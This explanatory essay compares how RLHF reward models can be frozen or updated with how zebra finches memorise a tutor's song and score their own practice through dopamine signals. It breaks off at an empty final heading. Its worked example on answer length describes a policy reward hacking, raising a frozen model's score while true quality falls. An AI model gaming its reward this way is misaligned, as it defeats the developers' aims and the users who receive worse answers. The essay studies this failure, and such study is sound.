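# Should learned reward models be frozen early or keep updating? Evidence from songbirds and RLHF

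## What does it mean to freeze or update a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. Developers collect human judgements of a system's outputs, fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores outputs in place of people, who could not grade every output of a long training run.

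Unlike a chess program's reward, which comes from the rules of chess, a reward model is fitted to data, so its makers have to decide when to stop fitting it. They can freeze it before they train the system on it, or keep refitting it as the system changes. A frozen model reflects the system's earlier outputs, and its scores may be badly wrong for later ones. An updated model can drift away from what people wanted because its raters' judgments shift or because it learns from its own errors. Songbirds face a similar problem. In many species, a young bird memorises an adult's song, practises for weeks against that memory, and then largely stops changing its song.

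### From demonstrations to a trained policy

Researchers call the system being trained the policy, a term for any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually a whole answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, describes a standard three-step recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT.

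The recipe starts with demonstrations, which are good answers that people write to sample prompts. The model learns to imitate them, and InstructGPT used about 10,000. But good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

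So the next step collects pairwise comparisons. The imitation-trained model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this. To turn choices into scores they needed an assumption about how choices arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets

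P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If the two scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the recorded pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

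The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any predicted choice. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can never reveal absolute quality. A score of 12 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

In the last step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No rater needs to look at these answers. Developers usually hold the policy back with a penalty, so that it maximises

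average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. It is estimated by sampling outputs from the current policy and averaging the logarithm of each output's current probability divided by its starting probability. It is zero when nothing has changed, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes movement. Liu and colleagues derive the best policy under this objective, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one answer scores 3 points above another, its odds against the other rise about twentyfold with β = 1, but only by a factor of 2.7 with β = 3.

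The penalty limits how much the policy can exploit a bad score, but it doesn't identify which scores are bad. Some developers now omit it; *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples.

RLHF is now only one part of how a language model is trained after its initial training on text. Lambert discusses it alongside a newer method that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. When a program can check the answers, there may be no reward model to freeze, so the choice between freezing and updating matters most for tasks where quality is a matter of judgement.

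### Four parts that can be fixed or left to change

"Frozen" can describe several parts of this system, and whether one of them is fixed says little about the others.

The standard is what counts as good. In RLHF, it is people's considered judgement, which nobody can access directly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has separate notation for the true reward function, which trainers would like to maximise, and the proxy they maximise instead. The standard can change because people change their minds, and trainers can't freeze it in code.

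The reward model is the proxy. Freezing it means keeping its parameters fixed while a policy trains on it.

The critic is a running estimate of the score to expect, and people often confuse it with the reward model. Training algorithms rarely use raw scores and instead compare each answer's score with the expected score. Suppose the policy's answers to some prompt average 5 points. Training then makes an answer that scores 6 more probable. If the average later rises to 8, the same answer still scores 6 on the same frozen reward model, but training now makes it less probable because it is 2 points below the average. The critic has to keep updating as the average changes, and Lambert notes that its training targets change as the policy changes. Some algorithms have no learned critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization, for instance, samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average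 score as the expected score. A system can therefore keep its reward model completely frozen and still update the expected score at every step.

These labels describe roles, and one network can fill two of them. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports experiments that used a frozen critic as the reward, on tasks where a checker could have supplied the answer. In the healthy runs, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend over 310 training steps, even though the policy was changing. So we can't tell from a component's name whether it is safe to freeze.

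The policy is the part that training is meant to change. Developers normally freeze it at release. They also keep a frozen copy of the starting policy throughout training, because the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from that copy.

### Frozen, iterated and online

In the frozen regime, developers fit the reward model once, on outputs of the starting policy, and leave it unchanged during policy training, as in the three-step recipe described above. This takes little human time and gives the policy a fixed target.

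Iterated updating means repeating the whole RLHF round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) divides each round into collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy on it. In each new round, raters judge outputs from the latest policy. Developers choose whether to train the new reward model on the old comparisons too, and whether to continue from the last policy or start again from the initial one. Meta's Llama 2 went through five documented rounds of RLHF. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, but their makers have not published full details, so outsiders cannot tell how often they refit a reward model. Lambert also reports a common belief that comparisons work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one, but adds that the evidence for this is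 not well documented.

Online updating refits the reward model continually while the policy trains. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used this method on nine video games. The agent first imitated an expert player. An annotator then compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each clip under two seconds long. In most runs the annotator was a program that used the game's real score. The reward model trained on all the labels collected so far, the agent kept playing, and the cycle repeated. The schedule with the most labels used 500 at the start and 6,300 more during training. Online updating lets an annotator mark down a bad habit as soon as it appears in the clips. When the team froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them, some of those agents exploited flaws in the reward models.

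Iterated and online updating differ in degree, since even the Atari agents trained for a while between refits. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, would ideally refit the reward model after every change to the policy, but they judge this computationally infeasible for language models and refit in stages. Their updates don't require new judgements, because they reuse the original comparisons and give more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. This saves raters' time but provides no judgements about kinds of answers that no rater ever saw.

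### The songbird as a natural case

A songbird learns its reward from a demonstrator. A young male zebra finch, the songbird most studied in laboratories, listens to an adult male tutor and memorises his song during an early sensitive period. Biologists call this memory the template. The young bird's first attempts at singing are a variable babble, but he listens to himself as he practises, and over some weeks his song gets closer to the template. In the simplest account, the tutor provides an example but doesn't score these attempts, so the young bird has to score them himself. By about four months of age his song crystallises, or becomes stable and stereotyped, and he sings it for the rest of his life. Other species, such as canaries, keep learning new songs as adults.

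| Part | In RLHF | In a songbird (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | People's considered judgement | The tutor's song |
| Reward model | A model fitted to comparisons | The template, with whatever compares the bird's own song to it |
| Critic | A running estimate of the score to expect | A running estimate of how well the bird usually sings a passage |
| Policy | The language model | The circuits that produce song |

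The right-hand column is a working guess. Some part of the bird's brain has to compare its singing with the stored song to produce a score. The bird also copies one individual, whereas a reward model usually pools the choices of many raters who may disagree.

### A worked example: how long should an answer be?

A made-up example shows how freezing and updating can each go wrong. Suppose a language model's answers differ only in length, and let x be the number of paragraphs beyond a one-line reply. Some explanation helps the reader but too much gets in the way, so let the true worth of an answer be 4x − x². Answers with x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then worth 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, so the best answer has x = 2.

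At the start, the policy writes only answers of length 0 or 1, so raters compare those. The worths differ by 3, so raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula will prefer the longer answer 95% of the time. The simplest reward model is a straight line through zero. Its best fit is r(x) = 3x, which matches that preference rate exactly. More data on these two lengths would not change the fit.

If we freeze this model and train the policy on it, the policy lengthens its answers because longer ones score higher. An answer of length 2 scores 6 and has a true quality of 4, the highest possible. The score keeps rising past that length, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers. At length 4, an answer scores 12 but has a true quality of 0. Training past the point where true quality starts to fall is called overoptimisation, and raising the score without improving true quality is called reward hacking.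 In this example, neither results from careless rating or too little data.

A penalty on movement can help, but only if its strength is set well. Suppose the penalty for moving to length x is cx²/2, which is c times the KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means x apart. The policy then settles at length 3/c. With c = 1.5 it stops at 2, the ideal length, but with c = 0.75 it goes to 4. We can't tell which value of c is right from the comparisons of lengths 0 and 1.

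Ackermann and colleagues analyse the general version of this failure. A reward model that cannot represent human judgement exactly is fitted to approximate it as well as possible on the training outputs. If those outputs come from the starting policy, the resulting approximation is generally not the best one for a later policy's outputs, and even unlimited data from the starting policy does not fix this. Statisticians call this covariate shift (the distribution of inputs has changed) under misspecification (the model cannot represent the true function).

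The obvious remedy is to refit the reward model. Suppose raters now compare answers of lengths 2 and 3, worth 4 and 3. They prefer the longer one only 27% of the time, and the best straight line through these choices has slope −1. Under the refitted model, r(x) = −x, the policy that had reached length 4 starts to shorten its answers, as it should. But the new line is no more accurate than the old one away from the lengths it was fitted to. If the model were kept long enough, the policy would keep shortening its answers past length 2, down to 0. And if a developer saved the model and used it to train a new policy that starts at 0, that policy would keep giving one-line replies, because the model deducts a point for a first paragraph that is really worth 3. The refitted model is useful only near the policy whose outputs the raters had just judged.

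A straight-line reward model still fails if the old comparisons are kept. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, raters prefer the longer answer 61% of the time overall, so the fitted slope is about 0.45 and the policy again moves towards long answers. A curved reward model, r(x) = ax + cx² (where c is now a coefficient), recovers the true worth from the same comparisons. The early pairs require a + c = 3 and the later ones require a + 5c = −1, so a = 4 and c = −1. The curve needs both kinds of pair, because 3x, 4x − x² and 2x + x² all fit the early pairs equally well.

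Real reward models are large neural networks and far more flexible than a straight line. Ackermann and colleagues still assume that a reward model generally cannot fully represent human judgement. If they are right, some version of the problem occurs in practice, but we would have to measure how serious it is.

So far the example favours updating. Suppose instead that the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly at every length, but the raters themselves overvalue length by b points per paragraph, perhaps because they take a long answer as a sign of care. The reward becomes (4 + b)x − x², and the policy settles at length (4 + b)/2, where an answer's true worth is 4 − b²/4. Suppose also that b rises by 1 in each round of updating, as raters get used to the longer answers from the previous round.

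| Bias b | Length the policy settles at | Score on the current reward model | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 12.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

By b = 4 the policy is back at length 4 and its answers are again worth nothing, just as they were under the frozen straight line. This movement of an updated reward model away from the standard is called drift. The first round of drift lowers the answers' value by only a quarter of a point, which would be easy to miss, and the last lowers it by 1.75. Testing each reward model on fresh comparisons from the same raters would not expose the problem, because the model predicts those raters perfectly. Here the developers would have done better to freeze, because a reward model fitted while b was 0 and then left alone would have kept the answers at length 2.

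That verdict holds only if the standard did not change. If readers had really come to want longer answers, the updated reward models would have been right and the frozen one out of date. The raters' comparisons would look the same in both cases, so developers would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a test of whether people learn more from the longer answers.

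## When does a songbird fix the song it will copy?

Experimenters who study zebra finches choose the tutor's song, decide when a young male hears it, and measure weeks later how much of it he sings. They can therefore compare what he learned with a known standard, whereas developers can't look up the standard that a reward model should capture. In these experiments, most memorising happens between about day 25 and day 65 after hatching. A bird can memorise enough of a song within hours to copy it later, but a second tutor's song can still replace the first several weeks afterwards. So the finch seems to form his template, the memory of the song he will copy, early and fix it later.

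### Memorising and practising

White-crowned sparrows give the clearest evidence that memorising and practising are separate, because they do them in different seasons. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* (Yazaki-Sugiyama, 2024) describes how young sparrows hear adults in spring and start to sing in autumn. Sparrows that experimenters isolate between these two stages still develop normal songs, so the memory lasts for months without a reminder. Deafening them during that period prevents normal song, because they can no longer compare their own singing with the memory.

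In zebra finches, memorizing a song overlaps with practicing it, but experimenters can separate the two by removing the tutor early. In *Early acquisition of song in the zebra finch, Taeniopygia guttata* (1990), Bohner found that males who stayed with their fathers only until day 35, when they had barely begun to babble, copied the song as completely as males who stayed until day 100. In *Vocal practice regulates singing activity–dependent genes underlying age-independent vocal learning in songbirds* (2018), another team instead prevented practice by attaching a small weight to each juvenile male's neck during the day. The weight lowered his posture enough to stop him singing, but he could still eat and call. The birds heard their fathers' song but didn't sing from about day 30 until adulthood. This extended the period in which they could learn to sing, so the deadline for practice depends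 partly on practice itself and not only on age.

However, young birds seem to need to start singing before they can memorise a tutor's song. Leitão and Gahr (2024), in *Babbling opens the sensory phase for imitative vocal learning*, gave young males testosterone at day 16, which made them babble at about day 20 instead of day 27. The team removed the tutor at day 25. As adults, the early babblers sang songs that were 61% similar to the tutor's. Untreated birds with the same tutoring, who had not yet babbled when the tutor left, reached only 33%, about the same as birds with no tutor at all. The hormone alone doesn't explain the difference, because other birds that were given testosterone but silenced during their few days with the tutor also failed to learn.

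Birds that babbled early still began copying at the usual age, about day 50, when their songs first became recognisably closer to their tutor's than to a stranger's. So the order appears to be babbling, then memorising, then weeks of matching. Leitão and Gahr conclude that a bird has to hear his own voice before he can memorise another bird's song, but the circuits responsible are unknown.

### Seventy-five seconds of song

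Deshpande, Pirlepesov and Lints (2014), in *Rapid encoding of an internal model for imitative learning*, tested how little song a young bird needs to hear to copy it. They separated chicks and their mothers from all adult males at day 7, and later housed each young male alone in a sound-insulated box. On a single day (35, 45 or 60), he could pull a string to play an adult's song from a loudspeaker behind a plastic model of a male. The song was a six-syllable phrase lasting 0.75 seconds, and each pull played it two to eight times. The session ended after 20 pulls, or about 100 phrases and 75 seconds of song, and lasted 2 hours 10 minutes on average (± 1 hour 46 minutes; the paper's discussion prints these figures as 2.10 and 1.46 hours). The bird then heard no other song until the team recorded his adult version at around day 90.

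The team scored how closely each adult song matched the recording in both the sound and the order of its syllables. Untrained birds averaged 17, the level expected by chance. Birds trained at day 45 averaged 30 and those trained at day 35 averaged 27, although the day 35 result was only just statistically significant. Birds trained at day 60 averaged 16 and had apparently learned nothing.

Most of these copies were poor by normal standards, but a few were as good as those of birds with weeks of tutoring. A second experiment, with a longer song of ten syllables, gave weaker results. Sound alone produced no significant copying at day 35 or day 45, and only some of the groups that also saw a video of the singer did better than untrained birds. These groups had just five to seven birds each. So 75 seconds can be enough, but these results don't show that it is enough for every bird and every song.

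In six of 17 birds, the babble changed on the day of training by more than its normal daily variation, sometimes before the session ended. Birds whose babble changed more that day also tended to copy the recording more closely as adults. The change was measured by how much the noisiness of a bird's sounds varied, which increases as formless babble turns into structured syllables. Among 14 birds, the training-day increase in this variation, measured over the most structured sounds, had a correlation of 0.67 with the similarity of the adult song to the recording. With so few birds, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

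Neither the amount a bird sang that day nor the sound of his earlier babble predicted his final score. Deshpande and colleagues think the birds differed mainly in how faithfully they stored the song. The data also fit another explanation, that some birds are better at changing their singing, which would raise both the early change and the final score.

### What closes the sensitive period?

The failure at day 60 suggests that age ends the period for learning a tutor's song. Those birds had heard no adult male since their first week, so they could not have already learned an earlier tutor's song. Deshpande and colleagues note that by this age the connections between neurons in HVC, a brain region that controls song timing, are already about as stable in many untutored birds as in adults.

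*Social influences on song learning in zebra finches* (Slater, 1995) summarises research finding that young males who meet a series of tutors copy one they encounter between days 35 and 65. If no male is singing nearby at that stage, they may learn much later, or fall back on the song they heard from their father as chicks.

In *Role of a telencephalic nucleus in the delayed song learning*, Morrison and Nottebohm (1993) showed that male finches raised in isolation can still copy new notes as adults. They raised some males in soundproof chambers and others out of sight of other finches, then introduced tutors once both groups had stable adult songs. The soundproofed birds copied an average of 2.7 new notes and the visually isolated birds 4.4, and many old notes changed or disappeared. Morrison and Nottebohm inferred that contact with a live tutor normally ends the period in which a finch can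 copy new notes.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The day-60 birds heard 75 seconds of a recording, whereas Morrison and Nottebohm's birds had a living tutor. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that very brief training may be especially vulnerable to a decline in plasticity. The evidence fits a combination in which birds need more exposure to learn as they get older and a good tutor ends learning sooner, though I wouldn't treat either factor as the whole cause.

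Hearing one tutor isn't enough to close the period in which a young bird can learn a song. In *Tracing development of song memory with fMRI in zebra finches* (2023), males lived with one tutor until day 32 and with a second from day 55 to day 65. By day 55 they were already copying parts of the first tutor's song, but as adults they had taken most of their syllables from the second. Bohner's birds show that a memory from before day 35 can support a complete copy, so the second tutor probably overrode a usable memory of the first. Staying open to learning may help a bird copy more accurately. *A memory-driven auditory program ensures selective and precise vocal imitation* (2021) points to evidence that the early memory can miss fine detail, and that hearing the song again during practice helps a bird copy it precisely.

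Much of the neuron-level work on closure concerns inhibition, in which some cells quieten others, mostly by releasing the chemical GABA. In *Auditory experience-dependent cortical circuit shaping for memory formation in bird song learning*, Yanagihara and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016) recorded single neurons in the caudomedial nidopallium (NCM), a higher auditory region. Before tutoring, none of 29 neurons of one common type responded selectively to the tutor's song. Afterwards 27 of 207 did, compared with 2 of 233 in untutored birds. The share of selective neurons didn't grow as the birds' own songs improved, which suggests that these neurons reflect what a bird has heard rather than what he has learned to sing. When the researchers blocked GABA's action, selective neurons also responded to other songs until the drug wore off.

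That links inhibition to the memory but doesn't show that it closes the critical period. The evidence for closure comes mainly from HVC. *Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period* (Heim, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier recordings in which inhibitory cells there became more active when a bird heard familiar tutor syllables, but not new ones. This inhibition could protect what a bird has learned from further change. Lifting it in adults let them add new syllables, although these didn't copy the song the experimenters were playing.

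The number of inhibitory cells doesn't explain why the learning period closes. *Inhibitory cell populations depend on age, sex, and prior experience* (2020) found no overall effect of tutoring on the density of these cells in males' song pathways up to day 65. It also cites a study in which untutored males had more of one type of inhibitory cell in HVC by day 120 than normal males. If extra cells closed the period, untutored males should have fewer, because they can still learn as adults. What the cells respond to may matter more than their number.

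### Song without a tutor

A male who never hears a tutor still develops a stable song, but it has fewer kinds of syllable than normal song, and its sounds are simpler and often abnormal. How abnormal the notes are depends on how isolated the bird is. Morrison and Nottebohm found that birds kept in soundproof isolation sang many abnormal notes, while birds kept only out of sight of others sang notes that resembled those of colony birds.

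The bird therefore has some inborn idea of song, but a rough one. Yazaki-Sugiyama describes the ethologist Peter Marler's proposal that an inborn template first acts as a filter, steering a young bird towards songs of his own species, and later guides his singing if he never hears one. Results from sparrows support the filter. Young song sparrows that heard recordings of their own and other species copied a few songs of their own species very faithfully, and young swamp sparrows chose only songs built from their own species' syllables. The inborn guide also has some support. When untutored finches start a colony, their song moves partway back to normal as later generations learn it.

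In RLHF terms, these preferences act mostly on the training data. They narrow down which examples a bird will learn from, and the tutor supplies the details.

### Learning to score by learning to cancel

*Correctness is its own reward* (2026), a modelling study from Duke University, proposes that a single auditory circuit both stores the tutor's song and compares the bird's own singing with it. Researchers have usually treated these functions as separate.

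The simulated circuit receives sound and a timing signal from HVC. Different HVC cells fire at different moments of the song, so which cells are firing indicates the current moment. The model assumes that this signal also runs while the young bird listens to his tutor, because recordings from juveniles have found HVC cells that respond to tutor song.

Inside the circuit, excitatory cells respond to sound and inhibitory cells suppress them. In the version that worked best, the connections between the two types strengthen when the cells they join are active together. Each time the tutor's song excites a group of cells, the inhibition onto those cells gets a little stronger. After many repetitions, the inhibition cancels most of the response to the sound that usually comes at each point in the tutor's song. A different sound at that point still produces activity, which signals an error.

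A made-up example with three sound channels shows how this affects the score. At one moment, the tutor's syllable has strengths (1, 0, 1) and a wrong syllable has (0, 1, 1). The error is the total difference between what the bird hears and what the circuit subtracts. The circuit subtracts nothing before learning, (0.5, 0, 0.5) halfway through, and (1, 0, 1) at the end.

| What the bird hears | Error before learning | Halfway | After learning |
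|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tutor's syllable | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong syllable | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In this example, silence scores best at first, and the tutor's syllable scores best by the end. The simulated circuit showed the same shift. Early in learning, it also became more sensitive to wrong sounds, which the example leaves out.

The Duke team then tested whether the error signal was good enough to learn from. After the circuit had finished learning, they attached a simple reinforcement learning agent that built each syllable's spectrogram (a picture of its pitches over time) by mixing basic sound patterns. The agent's reward was the negative of the circuit's average activity. Within 2,500 trials, the agent produced syllables that closely matched the tutor's. When the team scrambled the circuit connections that held the memory, the agent learned much less well.

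If the model is right, the finch's circuit learns its reward model from the tutor's song, so it is most reliable for songs close to the tutor's, which is where training should end. The usual reward model in RLHF is most reliable at the start of training, because it learns from raters' judgments of the starting policy's outputs.

The example also suggests why this learning should stop before practice is well under way. If the circuit kept adjusting while the young bird repeated the wrong syllable, the subtraction would move towards (0, 1, 1), the error would shrink to 0, and the wrong syllable would get a perfect score. To keep learning safely, the circuit would need a way to learn from the tutor's voice while ignoring the bird's own.

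The journal eLife published the study with two reviews. Both reviewers liked the central idea but had reservations. One accepted that the best version fitted the brain recordings better than three alternatives, but said that the study didn't explain why, and wanted to see what happens when only one direction of the connections between excitatory and inhibitory cells can learn. The reviewer also pointed out that the circuit produces a detailed pattern of errors, which the agent then reduces to a single average, so the purpose of the detail is unclear. The agent's results show only that such a signal is sufficient for learning, not that a bird learns this way. The other reviewer found the account of the learning rule confusing and noted that self-guided reinforcement learning is an older idea than the abstract implies.

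Caution is also warranted because the brain recordings came from adult males, while the model describes juveniles during tutoring. The model also leaves out the role of hearing one's own babble, which Leitão and Gahr found that a bird needs before he can memorise anything.

### Where the template is

The Duke model treats several connected auditory areas as one circuit, and experiments haven't settled which of them, if any, holds the template. NCM is a strong candidate because it contains tutor-selective neurons. Yazaki-Sugiyama also reports that killing the NCM neurons that respond to the tutor's song disrupts learning in juveniles but not in adults. However, damage to a region can impair a bird's ability to tell songs apart without erasing a memory, so such experiments are hard to interpret.

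Other findings suggest that HVC stores the memory of the tutor's song. Cutting one of its auditory inputs before a bird hears his tutor prevents him from learning the song, but cutting it afterwards does not. *Learning-Related Neuronal Activation in the Zebra Finch Song System Nucleus HVC* (2012) leaves open the possibility that HVC and NCM each hold a version of the memory, or that NCM only relays it to a store elsewhere.

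A songbird may also have more than one template. Brothers copy different parts of their father's song, and a finch stops changing his song at about the same age regardless of how closely it matches the tutor's. Yazaki-Sugiyama argues that matching a memory of the tutor can't explain this by itself, and suggests that the bird also forms a template of his own song. In juveniles, the tutor-responsive neurons in NCM send connections to HVC, but these connections are gone by adulthood. An adult might therefore remember the tutor's song but no longer use that memory to guide his singing.

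## How does a young bird score its own practice?

To learn from his memory of the tutor's song, a young bird's brain must compare it with his own singing and pass the result to the circuits that produce song. Recordings from practising zebra finches suggest that dopamine, a chemical that changes how strongly neurons influence one another, carries this result. The amount of dopamine the brain releases depends on how well the bird sings a syllable compared with his recent attempts at it. So the bird appears to score his practice using both a fixed target, the tutor's song, and a baseline that moves as he improves.

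*Data-Driven Analysis of Zebra Finch Song Copying and Learning* (Brudner, 2021) treats the template as the parameters of a reward function, and the adult song as a fully learned policy that assigns a vocal movement to each moment of the song. It also cites a 1965 finding that birds deafened when young develop more abnormal songs than birds raised without a tutor, so birds seem to need hearing to use even the rough template they are born with.

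### Dopamine during practice

In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) recorded six young males from day 61 to day 100, by which time their songs had crystallized. The birds lived with their parents until about day 47 and then in isolation, so they heard no new tutor during the recordings. The team measured dopamine in Area X, a region of the basal ganglia (deep brain structures involved in learning actions) that is specialised for song. They used a virus to make neurons there produce a sensor that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it, and read the glow through an implanted optical fibre.

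The six birds sang 25 different syllables between them. The team described each rendition with 124 acoustic measurements and reduced these to 23 dimensions. They then calculated how far the rendition was from the typical adult version of that syllable, which they defined as the median of the bird's own renditions after day 90. A rendition counted as relatively good if it was closer to the adult version than the previous 11 renditions had been on average, and relatively poor if it was further away.

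Dopamine in Area X rises whenever a finch sings, so the team subtracted each syllable's average response for the day. Relative to that average, dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Between those extremes, better renditions were followed by more dopamine. The response peaked about a quarter of a second after the syllable began, and correcting for how loudly the bird sang made no significant difference.

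These comparisons can't establish that the baseline moves. A rendition that beats the previous 11 will usually also be close to the adult version in absolute terms, so a signal that reflected only closeness would give a similar result. Kasdin and colleagues therefore modelled each dopamine response as a weighted sum of the quality of the current rendition and of those before it. The current rendition had a positive weight and the earlier ones had negative weights, which shrank further back in time. If dopamine reflected only closeness, the earlier renditions would have had no weight. So a rendition of the same quality produced less dopamine after a good run than after a bad one. The length of history that fitted best varied between syllables and averaged 11 renditions, which is why the main comparison used 11.

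Dopamine also predicted how the song would change next. In blocks of 150 renditions, the team identified the direction of acoustic change that went with higher dopamine. Over the next 600 renditions, the bird's song moved in that direction on average. This shift was about 15% as large as the shift towards the adult song over the same period, so the dopamine direction captured only part of what was changing. When a syllable's development changed direction sharply, dopamine was correlated with the new direction, not the old one, which is hard to explain if dopamine merely reflects a trend already under way.

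This still doesn't show that dopamine caused the changes. Kasdin and colleagues say that showing this would require raising or suppressing dopamine after particular syllables in juveniles. Qi (2024), in *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning*, found that blocking one class of dopamine receptor in the same region slowed learning without reducing how much the birds sang. Learning therefore depends on dopamine there, but because the drug acts for hours, the experiment can't show that the signal after each rendition matters.

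A more basic limit is that Kasdin and colleagues measured quality against the bird's own adult song and had no access to the template. If dopamine steers a bird's song, his adult song is the result of that steering, so the signal would look accurate even if the template were a poor copy of the tutor's song. The team made one check against the tutor, using three syllables in which the young bird was just beginning to include a sound from the tutor's version. In all three, dopamine was higher after renditions that contained the sound. This supports the idea that the target comes from the tutor, but three syllables are few, and the team chose sounds that the birds did eventually learn.

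### A fixed target with a moving baseline

Researchers call this kind of signal a performance prediction error. Written as a formula, it is

δ = score − expected score.

The expected score does the same job as the critic's estimate in RLHF. Suppose a bird is learning a syllable with a target pitch of 600 Hz, and each rendition's score is minus its distance from the target. The bird sings the syllable at 570 Hz twice, once early in practice and once later.

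| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Target pitch | 600 Hz | 600 Hz |
| Usual pitch | 550 Hz | 580 Hz |
| Expected score | −50 | −20 |
| Score for singing 570 Hz | −30 | −30 |
| δ | +20 | −10 |

The score for 570 Hz stays the same because the target hasn't moved, but the bird learns to sing that pitch more often early on and less often later.

The expected score has to change as the bird's singing changes. In the computer simulation that Kasdin and colleagues compared with their data, the critic adds a fifth of δ to its expected score after each rendition. This makes the expected score a weighted average of past scores, in which the latest has a weight of 0.2 and each earlier score has 80% of the weight of the one after it. The last 11 renditions account for 91% of the average. Because a finch sings thousands of times a day, this baseline can follow changes within a single practice session,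 while the template has to last for weeks.

The simulation's learning rule keeps a moving baseline from leading the bird astray the way a moving target could. After each rendition, the usual pitch shifts in proportion to δ × e, where e is that rendition's random deviation from the usual pitch. Suppose the later bird, whose usual pitch is 580 Hz, sings 570 and 590 Hz equally often. These renditions score −30 and −10, respectively.

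With an up-to-date expected score of −20, δ is −10 for the low rendition and +10 for the high one. Multiplying each δ by its e (−10 and +10) gives +100 both times, so both renditions push the pitch up towards the target. If the expected score had been frozen at its early value of −50, δ would be +20 and +40, and the products would be −200 and +400. The low rendition would then push the pitch the wrong way, but the average would still be +100. As long as the expected score depends only on earlier renditions, freezing it makes learning noisier but doesn't change its average direction. Moving the target, by contrast, can change that direction. If the target dropped to 570 Hz, both products would become −100 with an up-to-date expected score, and the bird would learn to sing lower.

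The risk of drift therefore comes from updating whatever produces the score, and not from updating the critic.

### An actor and a critic in the brain

*Actor-critic reinforcement learning in the songbird* (Chen and Goldberg, 2020) proposes how the song circuits could carry out this kind of learning. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions, and both the actor and the critic learn from δ. Chen and Goldberg compare a motor region called RA to a piano keyboard where each key controls particular vocal muscles. The bird has to learn which keys to press at each moment of the song.

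HVC sends a timing signal that indicates the current moment in the song. Another region, LMAN, adds random variation to the song and sends a copy of each variation to Area X. When the copy and the timing signal reach the same cell in Area X together, the connection that carried the timing signal is marked for about a tenth of a second. If dopamine rises during that time, the connection gets stronger. The next time the song reaches that moment, Area X biases LMAN towards the variation that worked. In this scheme, only the timing connections change strength. The connections from LMAN provide a record of what the bird tried. This record solves the problem of which connections, out of a huge number, should get credit for a good result.

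HVC marks steps of 5 to 10 milliseconds, while the dopamine signal arrives about 50 milliseconds after an error and lasts about 100. The bird would therefore reinforce a stretch of song containing many steps. Chen and Goldberg suggest that this may even help, because the vocal muscles can't jump instantly from one setting to another.

The evidence that this system has a critic comes mostly from adults. Researchers played a short burst of song-like sound over some renditions of a chosen syllable, so that the bird heard himself make a mistake. Dopamine cells that project to Area X paused after these distorted renditions and fired in bursts after undistorted ones. The bursts were larger for a syllable that the researchers had distorted often, where an undistorted rendition was more surprising. In the ventral pallidum, a region that sends signals to the dopamine cells, most of the recorded cells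 paused just before the point in the song where distortion usually came. Chen and Goldberg take this as a prediction of poor quality, and so identify the ventral pallidum as the critic. In their account, an auditory region called AIV signals the errors the bird has just heard.

*Learning the sound inventory of a complex vocal skill* (Toutounji, Zai and colleagues, 2024) assigns these roles the other way round, with the ventral pallidum supplying the score and AIV the expected score. This fits a prediction error in which the expected score is subtracted from the score, because signals from the ventral pallidum tend to excite dopamine cells and signals from AIV tend to inhibit them. However, the paper acknowledges that another study found mixed signals in the ventral pallidum. The evidence that the brain computes a prediction error is thus much stronger than the evidence about which region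 supplies each part of it, and nobody has yet found how the circuits leading to the dopamine cells compare the song with the template.

### A second chemical signal

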